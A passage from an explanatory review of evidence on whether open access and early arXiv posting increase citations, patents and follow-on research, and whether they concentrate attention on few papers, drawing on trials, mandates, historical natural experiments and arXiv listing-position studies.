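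Davis thinks the additional readers were mostly people who use research but seldom publish it. People who write papers tend to work at institutions with good libraries, and they can ask a colleague for a copy. Some cite a paper after reading only the abstract, which is usually free. If he is right, free access helped a lot of people in a way that citations don't measure. Davis and Ginsparg both told Physics World that the result was not an argument against open access.

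### Harnad's objections and the test of mandates

Stevan Harnad, an information scientist and open access advocate, rejected Davis's conclusion. In *Confirmation Bias and the Open Access Advantage*, Harnad (2008) said that a year was too short, because in most fields researchers take longer than that to write and publish papers citing a new one. Davis had already defended the short period by citing Eysenbach (2006), *Citation Advantage of Open Access Articles*, which found a large difference within ten months among 1,492 articles in one journal. Authors had paid to make 212 of those articles free. But those authors chose whether to pay, and a difference caused by that selection could appear within months even if wider access takes longer to increase citations.

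The three-year trial largely answered the complaint about time. Harnad replied in *On Methodology and Advocacy* that the sample was small and that most of the closed articles became free after a year. The trial therefore mainly tested the effect of making an article free a year before the others, and it may have missed an effect that appears only when the others stay closed for longer.

Harnad's main objection was that neither trial included a group of articles that authors had chosen to make free, so nobody could tell whether these journals had the usual citation advantage. He was right that the trials didn't prove that selection causes the advantage elsewhere. But they didn't need such a group to measure the effect of free access, because the randomly chosen closed articles provided the comparison.

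His own team tried another way to deal with selection, using institutions that require researchers to put copies of their papers in a repository. This requirement should leave authors less room to choose only their best work. In *Self-Selected or Mandated, Open Access Increases Citation Impact for Higher Quality Research*, Gargouri, Hajjem and colleagues (2010) took 6,215 articles from four such institutions, including CERN and the computer science school at Southampton. They compared these with 20,982 articles from the same journals and years, matched by words in the title.

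Authors at the four institutions deposited about 60% of their articles, while the voluntary rate elsewhere was about 15%. Gargouri and his co-authors argued that if selection caused the citation advantage, the advantage should be smaller where authors had less choice. They found it just as large. It also remained after they adjusted for the article's age, the journal's impact factor, the number of authors and several other variables.

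The weak point is the 40% of articles that authors never deposited. In the invented example of 1,000 papers, suppose a mandate raises the share that authors post from 32% to 60%, made up of all 200 strong papers and half of the ordinary ones. The posted papers average 9.3 citations and the rest average four. The advantage is 133%, only slightly below the 143% before the mandate, even though free access has no effect on citations in the example.

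Gargouri and his co-authors recognised that researchers might neglect to deposit their weaker papers, but thought it implausible that this explained the result. That explanation seems quite plausible, because busy researchers may skip the paperwork for papers they value less. A better test would compare all of an institution's papers, deposited or not, before and after its deposit mandate began.

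### Estimates from changes in journal access

McCabe and Snyder (2014), in *Identifying the Effect of Open Access on Citations*, followed 100 journals in ecology, botany and general science from 1996 to 2005. They looked at each annual volume and asked whether its citations changed when the journal made it free. In simplified form, their model is:

ln(expected citations) = volume's usual level + year effects + journal's ageing curve + effect of free access

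The volume's usual level allows for quality, because it compares a volume with itself. The year effects allow for growth in the total number of citations. The ageing curve is needed because citations to these journals peak in the second year after publication and then fall, while journals often open volumes only after a delay. The estimate depends heavily on these adjustments:

| What the model allows for, besides year effects | Estimated effect of free access |
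|---|---|
| No adjustment for quality | +662% |
| Each volume's usual level | −8.7%, with great uncertainty |
| Each volume's usual level and the journal's ageing curve | +8.1% |

The first estimate is even larger than Lawrence's, which suggests how much of a raw gap can come from quality. The negative estimate comes from counting a decline due to age as an effect of free access. To separate the effects of age and free access, McCabe and Snyder used journals that opened several volumes at once. In 2001, for example, *Plant Physiology* opened its volumes from 1996 to 1999 together. The 1996 volume was in its fifth year after publication and the 1998 volume in its third, so a simultaneous jump in citations to both was unlikely to be due to age.

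The 8.1% is probably the best estimate of a gain from wider access, but it isn't very reliable. Volumes were fully free in only about 6% of the observations, and a different assumption about ageing changes the estimate by far more than eight percentage points. The effect also varied by journal rank, with the 50 highest-ranked journals gaining 8.6% and the 50 lowest-ranked losing 18.5%. McCabe and Snyder suspect that readers who can move easily between free articles leave the weaker ones for the stronger.

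An 8% gain is compatible with the first randomised trial, whose confidence interval went up to 10%. McCabe and Snyder also argued that a trial that opens scattered articles can't reproduce the effect of opening a journal's contents together on a broad platform.

In a much larger study, *Does Open Access Really Increase Impact?*, Maddi and Sapinho (2022) compared 3.5 million open articles with more than 11 million closed ones. They weighted the articles so that the two groups had a similar mix of years, subjects, journal impact, funding and other features. They called this a "large-scale randomized analysis", but nobody assigned any articles at random. Weighting can correct for differences that a database records, but not for an author's private opinion of which paper is better.

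Articles in fully open journals generally had fewer citations than comparable closed ones. Free articles in hybrid journals had 70% more citations in 2016, but only 9% more in 2020. Maddi and Sapinho wondered whether Sci-Hub, a pirate site with free copies of paywalled papers, had made legal access less important. Selection may also have weakened, because as libraries signed agreements that covered the fees for all their researchers, authors no longer had to decide whether a particular paper was worth paying for.

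Harnad told Physics World in 2011 that studies finding a citation advantage for open access outnumbered the rest by eight to one. This count means little if most of the studies share the same flaw. A 2021 review cited by Maddi and Sapinho rated 131 of 134 studies as being at high risk of bias. One source of bias is funding. *The influence of funding on the Open Access citation advantage* (Dorta-González and Dorta-González, 2022) found that articles with a repository copy had about 50% more citations than paywalled ones. But funded articles also had about 50% more than unfunded ones, and funders often require open copies. The repository advantage remained within both the funded and the unfunded groups, though authors in each could still choose what to deposit.

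### Being free, early and on arXiv in machine learning

Posting a machine learning paper on arXiv seldom changes whether people can read it for free, because the field's main venues don't charge readers. The few paywalled papers available for comparison are mostly in subscription journals, which differ from the big conferences in subject, speed and readership. Even a perfect estimate of how paywalls affect citations would be of little use to an author deciding whether to post now or wait for the venue's decision.

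In *Does Open Access Foster Interdisciplinary Citation?*, Nishikawa and Murakami (2024) compared citations to 2,078 computer science papers in fully open journals with citations to 28,940 closed journal papers in the field, all from 2017. The open papers received more citations from other fields but fewer from within computer science. Researchers in other fields may lack library subscriptions to computing journals, or the open journals may publish more work that interests them.

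The results from astronomy and physiology may also understate how much free access matters in machine learning. Kurtz and his team thought that access made no difference in astronomy because research there requires so many other resources. They expected it to matter more if the data were open too. Much of the data and code in machine learning is already public, and people at start-ups or small colleges can publish useful work without a well-stocked library. If the field's papers went behind a paywall, some of those people would probably cite fewer of them. But because nearly all the papers are free, this benefit goes to the field as a whole and gives no single paper an advantage.

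Posting early can still give a paper an advantage. A NeurIPS author who posts on the day of the 2026 deadline does so 141 days before the decision. If citations arrived at a steady rate from the day of posting, the paper would have about 39% more citations a year after the decision than if it had been posted on decision day, and 8% more after five years. Feldman and his co-authors point out that the gain could last if two researchers invent the same method and everyone credits the one who posts first. That researcher would benefit mostly at the other's expense, and the advantage disappears if both post early.

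Posting a paper on arXiv may also increase its citations by making it easier to notice. Researchers can study this effect separately at ICLR, where submissions are public during review whether or not they are on arXiv. If the arXiv papers were cited more, little of the difference would come from their being free or available early. Some of it would still come from selection, since authors decide which submissions to post.

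A randomised trial could remove that problem. Feldman and his co-authors proposed that conferences ask for volunteers and choose at random whose papers go on arXiv before review. Elazar and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had run a randomised trial of posting before review. Such a trial would be awkward to organise, because an author who fears that someone else will publish the same idea won't want the decision to post early made at random.

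Computer science now has its own natural experiment on the effect of free access. On 1 January 2026 ACM opened the part of its library that was still closed, including many papers that had no copy on arXiv. Researchers could compare the change in citations to those papers with the change for ACM papers that were already free elsewhere. Enough citations will take a few years to build up, and many other things in computing are changing at the same time, but no author chose which papers to open.

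## Whether open access leads to more follow-on research and invention

The Budapest declaration predicted that open access would accelerate research, but citations are a poor test of that. Researchers cite papers to give background or to please a reviewer, as well as to build on them. Citations can also shift from one paper to another without anyone doing more research. And they leave out most engineers, doctors and company founders who use a result without publishing a paper.

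New lines of research, newcomers to a field, patents and products are better signs of progress. Economists have mostly used patents, because these list scientific papers the invention may have drawn on. Lawyers and patent examiners often add the references on the front page to meet legal requirements. Inventors are more likely to have chosen the references in the body of the text, so these are better evidence that somebody used the research. Patent data exclude inventions that companies keep secret or don't bother to patent, which is a particular problem in machine learning.

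Good studies of these outcomes are scarce. Tsipouri, Liarti and colleagues (2025) found 27 usable studies for their review, *The economic impact of open science*. Only eight concerned access to papers, and only two of those dealt with innovation.

### Comparing two changes

Most of the stronger studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a funder makes its researchers' papers free, and inventors then cite those papers more often. The new rule may be the reason, or inventors may be citing all papers more often. To find out, a researcher also measures the change for similar papers that the rule didn't cover. The numbers here are invented:

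| Patent citations per 1,000 papers | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers the rule covers | 40 | 60 | +50% |
| Similar papers it doesn't cover | 30 | 36 | +20% |

Without the rule, citations to the covered papers would presumably have risen 20% too, to 48. They rose to 60, which is 25% more than 48, so the estimated effect of the rule is 25%. The covered papers had more citations to begin with, perhaps because they were better, but this doesn't matter as long as their proportional advantage would have stayed the same without the rule.

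The method fails if something else changed for only one of the groups at the same time. Researchers can't rule this out completely, but they can check whether the two groups followed the same trend in earlier years and whether an "effect" also appears among papers whose access didn't change.

### Patents after two American mandates

In 2008 NIH began requiring free online copies of the papers it funded. Bryan and Ozcan (2021), in *The Impact of Open Access Mandates on Invention*, found that the share of these papers that were free to read rose by 50 percentage points, and that patents then cited NIH-funded research 12% to 27% more often. They counted references in the body of US patent applications filed between 2005 and 2015. Patent citations didn't change for research without NIH funding, or for NIH-funded papers in journals that the mandate didn't affect, so a general rise in patent citations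 probably doesn't explain the increase.

More citations don't necessarily mean more inventions. An inventor who would once have cited a paywalled paper from another funder may now cite a free NIH paper instead and build the same device. Citations to other research didn't visibly fall, which is some evidence against this substitution, but a loss spread over a very large number of papers might be hard to see.

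*The impact of open access mandates on scientific research and technological development* (Probst, Lohmann and colleagues, 2023) examines a similar rule at the US Department of Energy. From October 2014, the department's 17 national laboratories had to make their articles free within a year of publication. The study covered more than 350,000 articles published in 20 journals from 2012 to 2018 and compared those by laboratory researchers with the rest.

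After the mandate, patents cited the laboratories' articles 42% more often in the body of the text, but front-page citations didn't clearly increase. The increase came from patent holders with few patents, who cited the articles 49% more, while those with many patents showed no clear change. This makes sense if small firms were the ones without journal subscriptions. In a Danish survey that Probst and colleagues cite, 68% of firms reported difficulty accessing research.

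The 42% estimate may be too high. The free share of the laboratories' articles rose from about 60% to 90%, while the share for other articles hardly changed. If the effect is proportional to the number of papers opened, a ten-point rise in the free share raised patent citations by 14% at the laboratories but by only 2% to 5% for NIH research. Energy companies may have had worse access to journals than drug companies, which could explain the difference. But reviews had also criticised the laboratories for weak links with industry, and the estimate would include the effect of anything else the laboratories did after 2014 to strengthen those links. Laboratory articles in journals that were already free also seemed to gain patent citations, though the gain was small enough to be chance.

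### Scientists cited the newly free papers about as often as before

Neither mandate had a measurable effect on academic citations in these two studies. *Mandating Access* (Staudt, 2019), by an economist at the US Census Bureau, looked at citations in more detail. It compared about a million NIH-funded articles with several sets of similar articles and counted the citations each article received within two years.

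Staudt's estimates varied widely with the comparison group and the model. The largest was a gain of 22.4%, but even that was compatible with no effect, and some estimates were negative. The estimates he found most credible were 3.7% or less, with confidence intervals reaching just under 8%. The published version (2020), which used 600,000 NIH articles, also concluded that the effect was modest. One reason to expect a low figure is that an article could stay behind its paywall for the first 12 of the 24 months, although he got similar results with other citation measures.

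Staudt also looked at the researchers most likely to lack subscriptions. The largest of his more credible estimates were gains of 6.5% in citations from poorer countries (upper limit 18.0%) and 4.3% in citations from authors at companies (upper limit 9.6%). The result for companies may differ from the patent studies because company scientists who publish papers probably work at firms with decent libraries, while a small firm that files a patent may employ nobody who publishes.

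Together, the studies of the two mandates fit Davis's explanation for the results of his randomised trials, which was that free access mostly helps people who use research but rarely write papers.

Free access helps inventors only if they find the papers. *Discoverability matters* (Maddi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) found that patents disproportionately cite free articles in established subscription journals, even though articles in fully open journals were at least as close in wording to the patents that cited them. It attributes this to inventors and patent offices relying on search tools and reputations that favour the older journals. *Linking Science and Industry* (2025) similarly found that patents cited paywalled papers in well-known journals more often than papers in fully open ones, though papers with a repository copy were cited most often. Neither study tested the effect of a change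 in access, so the established journals may simply publish more of the research that inventors need.

### Cheap reprints of German science books

*Effects of Copyrights on Science* (Biasi and Moser, 2021) studies what happens when science books get cheaper. During the Second World War, the US government seized German-owned copyrights and, from 1942, let American publishers reprint German science books. The reprints cost 25% less on average.

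They compared citations to the reprinted books in chemistry and mathematics with citations to similar Swiss books, which Americans couldn't reprint because Switzerland was neutral. They also compared authors writing in English, most of whom were in the United States, with authors writing in other languages. Together, these comparisons control for growth in American science and for changes in how useful the German books were to everyone. English-language citations to the reprinted books rose by 67%. The American Economic Association gives the gain as 0.202 citations a year, or one extra citation per book every five years. The percentage is large because the books had very few citations to begin with.

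Other records suggest how this happened. A catalogue of American library holdings indicates that less wealthy institutions could now buy the books, Biasi and Moser write in a summary for the Cato Institute. Cards in the backs of library copies show that scientists began borrowing them around 1946, and first loans peaked around 1955, about when citations did. Scientists within 25 miles of a copy began citing the books more than scientists further away. The number of new mathematics PhDs also increased near the books, and the number of US patents using knowledge from the books rose by 15%. PhDs and patents are closer to new research and invention than citation counts are. The geographic evidence is weaker, because libraries chose which books to buy and may have bought them where research was already about to grow.

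The publishers presumably reprinted the German books that Americans most wanted, and matching these to Swiss books with similar earlier citations can't fully correct for this. War had also disrupted the ordinary trade in German books, so some of the gain may have come from being able to get a copy at all rather than from the 25% discount.

### What scientists lost in the First World War

*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studies a loss of access to research. The First World War, and the boycott of scientists from Germany and its allies that followed, cut researchers off from colleagues on the other side. After 1914, scientists cited recent work from abroad less often, and the titles of papers from different countries grew less similar.

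The three economists wrote for the LSE that papers citing the newest and best research are more likely to become highly cited themselves. But this could be because the best scientists form networks and cite each other, as the founders of quantum physics did. To address this problem, they compared how the war affected scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with how it affected those who had relied on leading research from their own country, and who therefore lost less access to the research they relied on.

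The scientists who lost more access to research became less productive. They introduced fewer new scientific words, a rough measure of new ideas, and fewer new words that later appeared in patents. According to Iaria and colleagues, productivity fell twice as much for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%.

Besides interrupting the supply of journals, the world war stopped visits, letters and joint projects, from which scientists can learn things that no paper contains. The study is good evidence that contact with the best work matters, but the effect of a paywall alone would probably be smaller.

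### Mice, genes and a language model

Some of the best evidence on openness concerns research materials rather than papers. Biologists use genetically engineered mice to study disease, and in the late 1990s NIH signed agreements that loosened restrictions on academics' use of certain kinds. In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) linked each kind of mouse to the paper that described it, then compared later research using the mice covered by the agreements with research using other mice.

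An early version of the study found significantly more follow-on research on the covered mice, mainly because scientists pursued more varied lines of research. In the published version, Murray and colleagues report that the agreements also brought in new researchers and didn't reduce the creation of new engineered mice. Scientists could already read about these mice before the agreements, so the gain came from being able to work with them.

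Access to data can also affect follow-on research. Tsipouri and colleagues describe a study of the human genome by the economist Heidi Williams. The company Celera sequenced some genes first and restricted their use for up to two years, until the public Human Genome Project sequenced them again. The restrictions reduced later research and product development on those genes by roughly 20% to 30%.

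The nearest equivalent in machine learning is the release of a model's weights. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers the weights of LLaMA, a large language model. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, tracked the activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared it with that of about 4,800 people working on popular software unrelated to AI. He excluded Meta's staff.

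The researchers' activity dipped in the week after the release, perhaps because they were trying out the model, then rose for several weeks. Habibi's estimates of the increase range from 40% to 140%, depending on the method and the period. Public contributions rose mainly among academics.

It is hard to know how much of this increase LLaMA caused. Language-model research was booming in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. Developers outside AI aren't a good guide to what the researchers would have done without LLaMA, because the two groups' activity was already growing at different rates before the release. OpenAI's GPT-4 followed in March and may have contributed, though the increase was smaller but still present when Habibi ended the count the day before. He says the data don't support strong causal claims. Editing code is also only an input to research, and the count would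 be high even if a hundred groups were adapting the same model in much the same way.

### Races and herding

One of the main arguments against early disclosure is that it may lead research groups to duplicate each other's work. When a preprint reports a promising result, every other group can see what to try next. Several may race to do it, and all but one may waste much of their effort.

Secrecy causes duplication too, because groups can't avoid repeating work they don't know about. For instance, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in internet cryptography. Publishing failed results would save even more effort than publishing successes, but researchers publish fewer of them. The natural experiments on mandates, books and mice don't show which kind of duplication is larger, because they mostly measure output, which can rise even if some of it is redundant.

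Herding is a longer-lasting version of the same problem. Suppose ten groups are working on a problem, and everyone can see that one approach has a 30% chance of success, while each of nine others has a 10% chance. If all ten groups choose the favourite, the field has a 30% chance of solving the problem, because an approach that fails for one group will fail for the others. If each group tries a different approach, and the approaches succeed or fail independently, the field's chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9⁹, or about 73%.

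Rewards affect how likely herding is. If only the first group to succeed gets credit, each of ten equally fast groups working on the favourite has a 3% chance of earning that credit, and any of them would do better by switching to a neglected approach. Groups have more reason to choose the favourite when latecomers can also publish something. Machine learning often rewards small improvements on popular methods, so it is probably more prone to herding than this winner-takes-all example.

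Most of the existing evidence suggests that openness makes research more varied. Easier access to mice led to more varied research, and scientists cut off by the First World War introduced fewer new words. But mice are a tool that scientists can use for many purposes, whereas a preprint with a record score on a standard test shows researchers which idea looks best. The wartime scientists also worked in a much smaller and slower research world. So these results show that openness can increase variety, but not that a daily flow of machine learning preprints does.

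### Incentives to invest

Openness may also discourage companies from doing expensive work, since it helps their competitors. Habibi cites Arora and others, who found that corporate laboratories have moved away from basic research and argue that the benefit to rivals is one reason.

The same could happen in universities. Tsipouri and colleagues describe a theoretical model in which researchers who must release their data after their first paper collect less of it, or delay publishing until they have used it for several papers. The model was presented without evidence that this happens, but the worry is sensible for data that takes years to gather.

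AI companies behave as if disclosure would hurt them. Habibi compared 86 language models using their scores on a common test marked out of 100. For every ten points by which a model beat the best open one, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release it openly. Google, Meta and Microsoft were more likely to release models than other companies, perhaps because they have many products that could benefit from outsiders' improvements. These are correlations among companies that could choose what to release, so they don't show whether a company that had to publish would have trained the model at all.

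Most of the natural experiments can't settle that question either. The German authors had already written their books when the United States seized the copyrights, so cheap reprints couldn't have discouraged them. NIH and the Department of Energy pay for research in advance, and scientists don't earn money from journal subscriptions. Williams found that Celera's restrictions held back later work, but she didn't estimate whether society was worse off overall, which depends partly on whether the company would have sequenced the genes without them. The mice are the best counterexample, because scientists kept creating new ones after the rules loosened. But those academics were motivated by grants and reputation, which don't give a company's investors a return.

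The case for openness is therefore strongest when someone has already paid for the work and the researcher's reward is recognition. Most academic machine learning meets these conditions, but a training run whose cost a company hopes to recover through sales does not.

### When papers are already free

An open-access mandate like NIH's would make few additional machine learning papers free, because most already are. Free access seems to have helped small patent holders in energy research, but small firms in machine learning already have it, so opening the remaining papers won't bring another gain of that size.

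The usefulness of a free paper also depends on what else the research requires. Biasi and Moser found that the gain in citations for a given fall in price was 88% larger in mathematics, where people needed little more than pen and paper, than in chemistry, where they needed a laboratory. Machine learning includes both kinds of work. A student can test many ideas on one ordinary graphics card, but a paper about training the largest models is of limited use to anyone who can't afford thousands of specialised chips. For that kind of research, free computing time might help more than any further change in publishing.

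Models and data fall in between, since they are expensive to make but cheap to copy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined more than 250 publications that relied on open model weights and more than 130 that used closed models. It sorted the work into eight types of use. Five, such as compressing a model or combining it with another, were possible only with the weights, and two more mostly needed them. Researchers with closed models did little except send them prompts and study the answers. Like the studies of mice and genes, this suggests that sharing materials allows work that a paper alone doesn't, though it doesn't measure how much extra research open weights cause.

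The effect of leaving methods unpublished is harder to assess. If the results from the First World War apply, losing a few of the very best papers could do disproportionate damage, and the leading AI companies are withholding some of the methods that other researchers would most like to read about. But staff move between these companies, and competitors often work out a method for themselves within months, both of which were harder between opposing sides during the war.

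## Whether open posting concentrates attention on few papers

Open posting could spread readers over more papers or lead most of them to the same few. Free access, the number of papers, and the lists, feeds and search tools that help readers choose could each narrow attention. There is little good evidence that free access narrows attention. The evidence on the number of papers and on ranking tools is better, but most of it comes from outside machine learning.

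### How to measure concentration

Researchers usually use citations as a stand-in for attention. Suppose ten papers have 50, 20, 10, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 citations, for a total of 100. The simplest measure of concentration is the share of citations that goes to the top papers. Here the top 10%, a single paper, has half.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, takes every paper into account. It is the average difference in citations between two papers picked at random, divided by twice the average number of citations. It is 0 if all papers have the same number of citations and close to 1 if one paper out of many has them all. The Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market, is the sum of the squares of each paper's share of the citations.

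| Measure | Ten equal papers | The ten unequal papers | The same ten plus an identical copy of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of the single most cited paper | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Herfindahl index | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

The last column shows a field that has doubled in size with no change in inequality. The Gini coefficient and the share of the top 10% stay the same, but the Herfindahl index halves. A falling Herfindahl index is therefore weak evidence of falling inequality in a growing field.

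### The dispute over online journals

The best-known case that online access narrows citation is *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (Evans, 2008), by James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago. Evans combined the citation records of 34 million articles with the dates when journals put their issues online. He compared each journal with itself over time and adjusted for the general growth in citations and the length of articles and reference lists.

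Evans found that each additional year of issues a journal put online for free was associated with 14% fewer distinct articles being cited. He estimated that five more years of both free and paid online access would cut the number of an average journal's articles cited in a given year from 600 to 200. He thought that people leafing through printed journals had come across articles they weren't looking for, whereas online searches and links led them quickly to articles that others were already citing.

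Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, studied 27 million papers and found that citations had become less concentrated. In the natural sciences and engineering, 80% of the citations that papers published in 1990 received within two years went to the top 23% of those papers. For papers published in 2005, they went to the top 28%. In medicine the figure rose from 24% to 33%. The Herfindahl index, another measure of concentration, also fell, though growth in the number of papers would have lowered it anyway. Only the humanities showed no clear trend.

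The two results are less contradictory than they look. Evans also found that researchers cited more distinct articles every year, but argued that the number would have risen faster if journals had not moved online. Larivière and his co-authors acknowledged that they had not tested the effect of online availability, so they couldn't rule out Evans's argument.

But the full size of Evans's estimate is hard to believe. If going online cut the number of cited articles by two-thirds in five years, something else would have had to triple it over the same period to keep it steady. His three critics said in a letter to *Science*, partly reproduced in Open Access News' *Online researchers have access to more articles but cite fewer* (2008), that he had ignored the delay between publication and citation and had measured a temporary effect of the move online. Carol Tenopir, who had studied scholars'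 reading habits since 1977, had found that they were reading from more journals.

Evans's results also differ for free and paid access. Ten more years of paid online issues raised the Herfindahl index within a journal from 0.088 to 0.105, while free issues lowered it slightly. Bill Hooker, a blogger quoted in Open Access News, concluded that the real cause might be subscription prices, which force libraries to concentrate on a few essential journals. But Evans found that free access did shift citations towards the leading journals in a subfield. McCabe and Snyder later also found that free access helped the highest-ranked journals and hurt the lowest-ranked.

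Even if free access narrows citation, the result may not be bad. Harnad (2008), in *Are Online and Free Online Access Broadening or Narrowing Research?*, suggested that researchers used to cite whatever their library could afford and could now choose the best work. He accepted that some researchers were probably just citing what others cited. It is hard to tell the two apart from citation counts, because both send more citations to the same papers.

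The Scholarly Kitchen's *online journal paradox* (2008) attributed the concentration of attention to the tools that came with online access, such as links to related articles and rankings by number of citations. This explanation matters more for machine learning than the dispute over access does, because nearly all of the field's papers are already free but readers still need some way to choose among them.

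### What happens when a field gets larger

Thirteen years later, Evans returned to the subject with Johan Chu of Northwestern University, this time looking at the number of papers. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from 1960 to 2014, divided into 241 subjects. They found that the most cited papers take a larger share of citations in years when a field publishes more. Electrical and electronic engineering is their main example:

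| Papers published in the year | Citations to the top 0.1% | Citations to the top 1% | Citations to the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The leading papers also become harder to displace as a field grows. Chu and Evans compared the ranking of a field's 50 most cited papers from one year to the next. The correlation was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000. In the largest fields, the top 1% of papers kept their yearly citations, while papers just below them lost about 17% of theirs each year.

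Chu and Evans offer two explanations. First, readers with too many papers to follow make sense of new work by relating it to papers they already know, so authors present their own work as an extension of famous papers and cite those. Second, when many new ideas appear at once, they keep each other from spreading. Chu and Evans compare a field to a pile of sand. If grains fall slowly, one grain can occasionally set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall fast, many small slides interrupt each other and none spreads far.

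The first explanation has some direct support. In the *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans followed individual authors in electrical engineering. When the field was ten times larger, the same author's citations were about two percentage points more likely to go to papers in the top 1%. Experienced researchers therefore changed their habits too, and newcomers can't be the whole explanation.

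Larivière and his co-authors looked at how evenly new papers share the citations they receive in their first few years, while Chu and Evans counted citations to papers of any age. Their results seem to conflict, but both could be right, since attention could spread more evenly over new papers while a growing share of all citations goes to old classics.

The top 1% also contains more papers in a larger field. If the stock of papers grew tenfold along with yearly output, the top 1% of the smaller field and the top 0.1% of the larger one contain the same number of papers. That number of papers received 8.6% of the citations in the smaller field and 5.7% in the larger one. Inequality increased, but engineers did not concentrate their citations on fewer papers.

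Field size may matter less than the raw figures suggest, because fields also age as they grow. In the raw figures, a tenfold increase in papers goes with a rise of almost 0.25 in the year-to-year correlation. After Chu and Evans adjusted for the year and for lasting differences between subjects, the rise was 0.09, about the same as from 15 years of ageing.

### Whether concentration means slower progress

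Chu and Evans suspect that large fields are stuck on old ideas. They measured disruption, which is high when later papers cite a new paper without also citing the older work it drew on. In fields with 1,000 papers a year, 49% of papers disrupted earlier work more than they built on it, compared with 13% in fields with 100,000.

They give a counterexample themselves. The most cited article in molecular biology dates from 1976 and has held first place every year since 1982, yet the field has kept advancing. Biologists cite the article because they still use its method of measuring protein. Progress may also happen in specialties too small to show up among the 241 subjects. And a disruption measure based on citations will fall if authors in large fields cite the classics more, even if their own ideas are new.

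A blog post about the study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), describes the argument as very plausible for theories but makes an exception for tools that a small laboratory can easily test, such as deep learning. Machine learning consists largely of such tools. Chu and Evans's figures are also consistent with sudden successes in large fields. Among papers published in 1980, those that reached the top 0.1% typically took nine years to do so in a field with 1,000 papers a year, but less than a year in one with 100,000.

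Open posting increases the number of papers, but probably not by much, since most computer science preprints later appear in a reviewed venue.

### The top of arXiv's daily list

The order in which readers see papers affects which ones they read, even when the order is unrelated to quality. arXiv provides unusually good evidence of this. In the early 2000s it announced new papers each weekday evening, roughly in the order they had arrived since the previous day's deadline of 16:00 US Eastern time. A paper that arrived a minute after the deadline would usually be at or near the top of the next day's list. Each entry included the full abstract, so a typical screen showed only two papers at a time.

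Authors noticed. In astrophysics, the ten minutes after the deadline brought five times as many submissions as any ten-minute period outside the half hour after it. Haque and Ginsparg (2009), in *Positional Effects on Citation and Readership in arXiv*, following up a discovery by the astronomer Jörg Dietrich, measured what the top position was worth for papers from 2002 to 2004. They compared the median paper in first place with the median paper further down the list:

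| Section of arXiv | Citations, all papers in first place | Citations, papers there by chance | Early downloads, all papers in first place | Early downloads, papers there by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | +83% | +44% | +82% | +53% |
| Particle physics, more mathematical theory | +50% | +38% | +61% | +44% |
| Particle physics, theory closer to experiment | +100% | +71% | +58% | +46% |

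Haque and Ginsparg used submission times to distinguish astrophysicists who aimed for the top of the listing from those who got there by luck. They assumed that people who submitted within ten minutes of the deadline were aiming for the top, and that people who submitted more than half an hour after it were not. They left out everyone in between. A late paper could still come first if few people submitted that day or if an administrator moved an earlier paper.

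Papers whose authors aimed for the top tended to be better, or at least more popular, with a median of 20 citations compared with nine for papers whose authors didn't. But position also mattered. The 44% gain for astrophysics comes from only 147 papers, so combining all the papers that reached the first three places by chance gives a more reliable figure. Those 930 papers had a median of 12 citations, a third more than the nine for papers in positions 10 to 40, although each had held its good position for only one day, several years earlier.

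Haque and Ginsparg think the extra readers on the first day produced a few early citations, which led more people to the paper. One weakness is that lucky papers often appeared on slow days, when the shorter list may have brought each paper more attention.

Haque and Ginsparg (2010), in *Last but not Least*, found that particle physics papers at the end of the list also did better than those in the middle. Some readers used another page that showed the list in reverse order. In computer science, about 85% of those who read the lists on the website used that page, and for these readers the best position was probably the last one before the deadline.

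A paper's position in arXiv's list probably still matters when machine learning researchers scroll through a narrow category, but many now rely on searches and recommendations instead.

A position effect makes success more random, but not necessarily more concentrated. Haque and Ginsparg expected it to matter less in the long run for the most highly cited papers, which people find anyway. They worried that an entire research community saw the same papers in the same order, so everyone's small biases favoured the same papers. Ordering lists by each reader's interests would reduce this problem. They also warned against imitating shops and news sites, which have commercial reasons to steer people towards what is already popular.

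### Papers that two popular accounts shared

Social media can have a similar effect. In *AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) studied the X (formerly Twitter) accounts of AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, who regularly shared new arXiv papers with a large audience. The papers were usually other people's work, and about half had been on arXiv for less than a day.

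For each shared paper, the study looked for other free papers from the same venue and year that had a number of authors in the same range and authors with similar citation records. A program then chose the candidate whose title and abstract were closest in topic. It found matches for 6,890 of AK's papers and 955 of Komatsuzaki's.

The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, about 1.7 times the median of 14 for their matches. The papers Komatsuzaki shared had a median of 31, about 2.6 times the median of 12 for their matches. Reviewers' scores were available for 939 pairs and didn't differ significantly, which suggests that reviewers didn't consider the shared papers much better.

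But an account that is good at picking papers that will become popular would produce the same gap even if nobody followed it. Reviewers' scores are a poor check on this, because a striking demonstration or a famous company's publicity can attract citations without impressing reviewers. The matching also ignored whether and when the comparison papers appeared on arXiv. Feldman and his co-authors had already linked early posting to more citations, so some of the gap may come from early posting or from whatever makes authors post early.

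Weissburg and co-authors tried to remove hidden differences in quality by using review scores as a control, assuming that a post on X can't change those scores.

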